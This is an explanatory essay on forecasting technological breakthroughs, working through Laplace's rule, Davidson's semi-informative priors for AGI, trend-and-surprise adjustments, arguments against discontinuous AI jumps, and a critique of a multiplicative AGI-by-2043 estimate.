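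If the goal needs two breakthroughs in sequence, it fails if there are none or only one. The chance of exactly one in 20 years is 0.4 × e^(−0.4), or 27 per cent. Subtracting this and the 67 per cent chance of none from 100 per cent leaves a 6 per cent chance of success. The table extends the calculation to longer periods.

| Breakthroughs needed in sequence | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
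|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 63% | 86% |
| Two | 6% | 26% | 59% |
| Three | 1% | 8% | 32% |

A forecaster who is unsure whether a goal needs one breakthrough or two is therefore unsure by a factor of five about the chance of reaching it in the next 20 years. If people can look for both breakthroughs at once, and each search independently has a 33 per cent chance of success, both would succeed 11 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as when one search has to wait for the other.

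With a fixed hazard rate, past failures don't affect the forecast. After 30 years without a breakthrough, the chance for the next 20 is still 33 per cent. But nobody knows the true rate, and failures are evidence that it is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks yearly chances of 10 per cent and 1 per cent are equally likely, so the average is 5.5 per cent. The probability of 20 years without a breakthrough is 12 per cent at the higher rate and 82 per cent at the lower one. After 20 such years, the forecaster should therefore reduce the weight on the higher rate from 50 to 13 per cent, and the average chance for the next year falls to 2.2 per cent.

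Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring the chance of a breakthrough, as the burst of AI proofs in 2026 showed. A forecaster who expects effort to grow should estimate the chance that each attempt succeeds, and then the number of attempts.

### Laplace's rule and the search for a unified theory

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating an unknown chance from a record of successes and failures. He started by treating every possible value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next one is:

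(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts that he believed the earth was 5,000 years old, so the sun had risen 1,826,213 times. The rule gave a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would not rise the next day. Critics called this absurd, but Laplace had explained that the rule applied only to someone who knew nothing except the record. An astronomer should be far more confident that the sun will rise. Likewise, a forecaster who knows more about a technology than its years of failure should use that knowledge as well as the rule.

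For a search that has failed for n years, the rule gives a chance of success within the next k years of:

k ÷ (n + k + 1)

Albert Einstein was already looking for a unified theory a century ago. With n = 100 and k = 20, the chance of finding one in the next 20 years is 20 ÷ 121, or about 17 per cent. But physicists could reasonably start counting from a different date, which would change the estimate.

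| Start of the search | Failed years by 2026 | Chance in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1687, Newton's theory of gravity | 339 | 6% |
| 1865, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism | 161 | 11% |
| 1926, around the time of Einstein's early attempts | 100 | 17% |
| 1967, the main paper on the electroweak theory | 59 | 25% |
| 1985, the turn to string theory | 41 | 32% |

A later start gives a higher chance because there are fewer failures to count. Someone who believes physicists had no serious candidate before string theory gets almost twice the chance of someone who starts with Einstein. The unit of time makes almost no difference here, since counting 1,200 failed months instead of 100 failed years also gives 17 per cent.

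The rule has a worse problem at the beginning of a search, when it gives success an even chance in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. No physicist should have been that confident in 1926. Because the rule starts out so optimistic, it will still be too optimistic after a century of failures, though less so.

Laplace's rule also gives about an even chance that the search will last at least another 101 years, roughly as long as it has lasted already. The physicist Richard Gott made similar predictions for the Berlin Wall and the human species. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that this reasoning suits only someone who can't identify any relevant time scale, so whether it applies has to be judged case by case. Physicists do know one relevant time scale, because experimenters have often needed decades to confirm a prediction. The 17 per cent is therefore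 too high for a *tested* theory unless the evidence that would confirm it already exists.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the search will succeed eventually. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane instead started with a 50 per cent chance that it never will. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that, with this starting point, the chance of success on the next trial shrinks with the square of the number of failed trials. For a unified theory of physics, a century of failure raises the chance that none will ever be found from 50 to 99 per cent, and leaves only a 0.16 per cent chance of finding one in the next 20 years.

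That result is much too pessimistic. It follows from Laplace's assumption that a theory, if one exists, would probably have turned up within a few years. On that assumption, a century of failure is overwhelming evidence that no theory exists. If physicists had expected a search of several centuries, the same failure would be much weaker evidence.

### Davidson's priors for AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to correct these faults. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, and had heard only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at the same cost or less.

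As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the basic model treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Davidson's main change to Laplace's rule was to lower the initial chance. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, his usual version gives a chance of success within the next k years, after n failures, of:

k ÷ (N + n + k − 1)

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule, which gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Davidson preferred N = 300, which gives 4 per cent.

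Davidson got this value from comparisons with other projects. The median time for 11 major achievements in science and engineering was 75 years, but he allowed for the fact that these were successes. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He also counted about ten transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 and expected fewer than one to arrive every 20 years, on average, so the yearly chance for each should be below 1 in 100. He considers all these arguments weak and thinks a reasonable person could choose a figure three times higher or lower.

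The start date matters much less in his model. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from 44 extra years of failure. If the first-year chance were 1 in 50, the same change would raise the forecast from 12 to 19 per cent.

Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they used were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would add an unusually large amount to the total effort so far. His central estimate rose to 8 per cent when he counted researchers' time and to 15 per cent when he counted computing. After averaging several versions and allowing a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI was impossible, he settled on 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent.

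A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that the model is useless because a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning. Nobody made a distinct attempt at AGI in 1956, but a first-year chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent in the model to an even chance of success within 299 years, and someone in 1956 could have had a view about that. The more serious difficulty is that people's views would have varied enormously.

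Counting from 1926 and using Davidson's N = 300 for AGI, the same formula gives a 20 ÷ 419, or about 5 per cent, chance of finding a unified theory in the next 20 years. Laplace's rule gives 17 per cent. Adding a 20 per cent initial chance that no such theory exists lowers the 5 per cent figure to 3.6 per cent. A century of failure raises that 20 per cent to only 25 per cent, a far more reasonable change than Haldane's.

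For AGI, current evidence should outweigh these priors. Davidson's model deliberately ignores how close AI is to the goal. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the model would give the same forecast if AI in 2026 could not hold a conversation. Davidson writes that such a prior is of little use when people can measure progress towards a goal or recognise clear precursors, just as nobody needs one to predict a new iPhone whose release date is public.

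Davidson calculated that his prior of 8 per cent would fall to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that the recent progress in AI was ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise tenfold, which takes 4.6 per cent to about 33 per cent. The same evidence would raise a prior of 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and one of 18 per cent to 69 per cent, so the prior can still matter a good deal even when the evidence is strong.

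Forecasts that do use current evidence have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, reports this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. It treats agreement between these methods as a stronger signal than any single method. But the methods all respond to the same new AI systems, so they aren't independent. The size of the shift also depends on the question. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for automating all labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

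Unified physics has no comparable evidence, so the prior has to do most of the work, and a forecaster should give a wide range.

### Combining a trend with surprises

When a trend does exist, a forecaster can start with it and then adjust for surprises. Suppose a trend gives a 50 per cent chance that a technology will arrive by year 25. Someone might also find a shortcut that the trend doesn't include. If the chance of this is 1 per cent a year, the chance that nobody finds one in 25 years is 0.99^25, or 78 per cent. The technology fails to arrive only if the trend and the shortcut both fail:

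1 − 0.50 × 0.78 = 0.61

The shortcut raises the forecast from 50 to 61 per cent. But the path that the trend follows may also be blocked, as happened to the old kinds of explosive, which could never have matched a nuclear weapon. A 20 per cent chance of a block reduces the trend's contribution from 50 to 40 per cent, so the chance that it fails is 60 per cent:

1 − 0.60 × 0.78 = 0.53

The two adjustments nearly cancel at year 25, but not at other dates. The next table assumes that the trend alone gives a 10 per cent chance of reaching the goal by year 10 and a 90 per cent chance by year 40. The last column shows the results if the block also stops the shortcut, as it would if the goal were impossible.

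| Year | Trend alone | With a shortcut | With a shortcut and a blocked path | If the block also stops shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| 25 | 50% | 61% | 53% | 49% |
| 40 | 90% | 93% | 81% | 75% |

Unpredictability makes both an early arrival and a long delay more likely. Adjusting for both a possible shortcut and a possible blocked path raises the chance of arrival by year 10 from 10 to 17 per cent, and the chance that the technology still hasn't arrived by year 40 from 10 to 19 per cent. Whether the middle date moves earlier or later depends on the chances of a shortcut and of a blocked path. In this example, a 29 per cent chance of a blocked path would leave the middle date at year 25.

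The 1 per cent is a judgement, and the result depends on it. Using AI Impacts' yearly rate of 0.1 per cent for very large jumps instead would raise the 50 per cent to only 51. But that rate covers only jumps in measures that already existed, while a shortcut could be a smaller advance or one that no existing measure would record. The calculation also assumes that blocks and shortcuts are unrelated. If researchers who hit a dead end turned to looking for alternatives, a block would make a shortcut more likely.

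A forecaster should also decide in advance what evidence would change the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for AGI forecasts: AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind late dates. A forecaster would sensibly choose triggers for moving the date later too, such as several years without improvement on tasks that people care about.

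### The case against a jump near AGI

The trend is a better guide if AGI is unlikely to arrive in a sudden jump. AI Impacts argues that such a jump is unlikely because large jumps are rare in technology generally. It reviewed about a dozen arguments that AGI is an exception and found none convincing, though it considers the question open.

One argument is that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could soon be copied millions of times. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer at once, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse, so the total quality of audio players doesn't jump. This reasoning fails for the hardest mathematical proofs, because a slightly less reliable AI may complete none of them. Once an AI is reliable enough, developers can try it on thousands of problems at once, as OpenAI did in 2026.

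AI Impacts also discusses thresholds, such as the point at which a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. It argues that if crossing a threshold is very valuable, people will spend more to cross it early, so the gain from crossing it will be smaller than it looks. This argument applies better to things that more money can reliably improve, such as the speed of a gun, than to discoveries. A million-dollar prize, for example, has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

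The possibility of AI improving itself is harder to assess. If AI helps to build better AI, each improvement could make the next one faster. AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common but rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, and asks for a quantitative model that shows why this one would. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. If that happens, the feedback will be real, but its strength will depend on how long the remaining work takes. If AI did half of the research instantly and people still did the other half at the old speed, progress would only double.

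Another argument is that AGI might perform impressively from the start, because it would be a new kind of thing. AI Impacts accepts that the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, but nobody had been trying to make flying machines wide. It expects any ability important enough to transform the economy to show up in broader measures that people were already improving, such as the profit a company can make from given resources. This is a good reason to watch broad measures, though it is less reassuring for someone whose job depends on a narrow one.

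AI's record so far mostly supports the low prior that AI Impacts gives to large jumps in measured performance, since neither the transformer nor reasoning models brought even ten years' worth of progress at once. But that prior applies to each measure separately. If a technology has 100 unrelated measures, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a very large jump, the chance that at least one will jump within ten years is 63 per cent. A forecaster can therefore expect a very large jump in at least one measure, even though a jump in any particular measure is unlikely.

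A low chance of a jump also doesn't mean AGI will arrive late. If AI keeps improving steadily but quickly, AGI could arrive within a few years without a jump on any measure.

### Multiplying the required steps

Some forecasters list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example for AI is a 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. It defines transformative AGI strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for no more than it costs to have humans do it. The table lists the paper's ten steps, with the probability of each if all the earlier ones succeed.

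| Step by 2043 | Estimate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | Unsettled, though AI has proved major theorems |
| Make AGI learn faster than people | 40% | Unsettled |
| Cut its running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | Done for some expert work |
| Make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Not done |
| Greatly expand production of chips and power | 46% | Unsettled |
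| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Avoid derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Avoid derailment by a pandemic | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% | No derailment so far |

Multiplying all ten gives 0.4 per cent. None of the individual estimates looks absurd for 2023, and only three are below 50 per cent. According to the paper, even a 10 per cent combined chance would require individual probabilities that feel unreasonably high.

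The usual objection is that the steps are correlated. If AI becomes cheap to run, for example, companies will have more reason to build chip factories. Two steps that each have a 50 per cent chance will both succeed 25 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if they always succeed or fail together. When a reader raised this, the paper's defenders agreed that several steps are "massively correlated" but said the estimates already allow for it. The 46 per cent for chips and power is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and they would have put it much lower otherwise.

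This answers the mathematical objection, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but it doesn't show that the estimates are high enough. To estimate the seventh step, a person has to imagine a world in which six difficult things have already gone right. People tend to judge it from the present instead, a mistake that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Small errors then compound. Few people can tell whether a single step should get 80 or 90 per cent, but ten steps at 80 per cent give a total of 11 per cent, while ten at 90 per cent give 35 per cent and ten at 95 per cent give 60 per cent.

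A more damaging objection is that some of the steps may not be necessary. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one reader thought AI was much worse than people at learning quickly, but still expected it to transform the world well before it caught up. The reader called the argument unnecessarily "conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to happen together. Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps gives the chance of only one route. If another route had a 10 per cent chance, the total would be just over 10 per cent, however small the product was.

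Paul Christiano proposed such a route. He thought automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI, and that this was among the most important considerations in forecasting it. AI systems that do research could then work on the missing steps, such as better robots and cheaper computing, so failure at one step would be less final than it is treated as being when the steps' probabilities are multiplied. This is plausible for problems that need ideas, but less so for chip factories and power stations, which take years to build even when everyone knows how.

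The clearest evidence against the paper since 2023 concerns running costs, where its estimate of 16 per cent is the lowest of the ten. At $25 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day would cost $200, but GPT-6 Astra solved physics problems of about that length for less than $3 each. The problems were well defined, and the paper's condition covers AI that can do a person's whole job, so the condition hasn't been met, but 16 per cent now looks much too low.

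Treating the cost step as certain would raise the total from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent, and treating the algorithms and fast learning as certain too would raise it to about 10 per cent. The five kinds of derailment have a smaller effect. The paper's estimates imply a 38 per cent chance of avoiding all of them for twenty years. If the risk is spread evenly, getting through the first three and a half years raises that chance to about 45 per cent and the total to about 12 per cent.

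The paper's strict definition has held up better than its cost estimate. AI in 2026 is cheap and very capable at some work but poor at other work, which is the kind of uneven system the definition excludes. Clumsy robot hands could delay the event the paper describes by many years. But the definition explains little of the disagreement with other forecasters. Removing the robots step raises the paper's estimate only from 0.4 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, whereas the expert panel's answers imply a 40 per cent chance by 2050 of an AGI that needs no robots.

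People can score the forecast in 2043, but one result may be only weak evidence of how good it was. If AGI in the strict sense has not arrived by then, a forecaster who gave it a 0.4 per cent chance will have done only slightly better than one who gave it 12 per cent, because both expected that outcome. If it has arrived, the second forecaster will have given it 30 times the probability that the first did.
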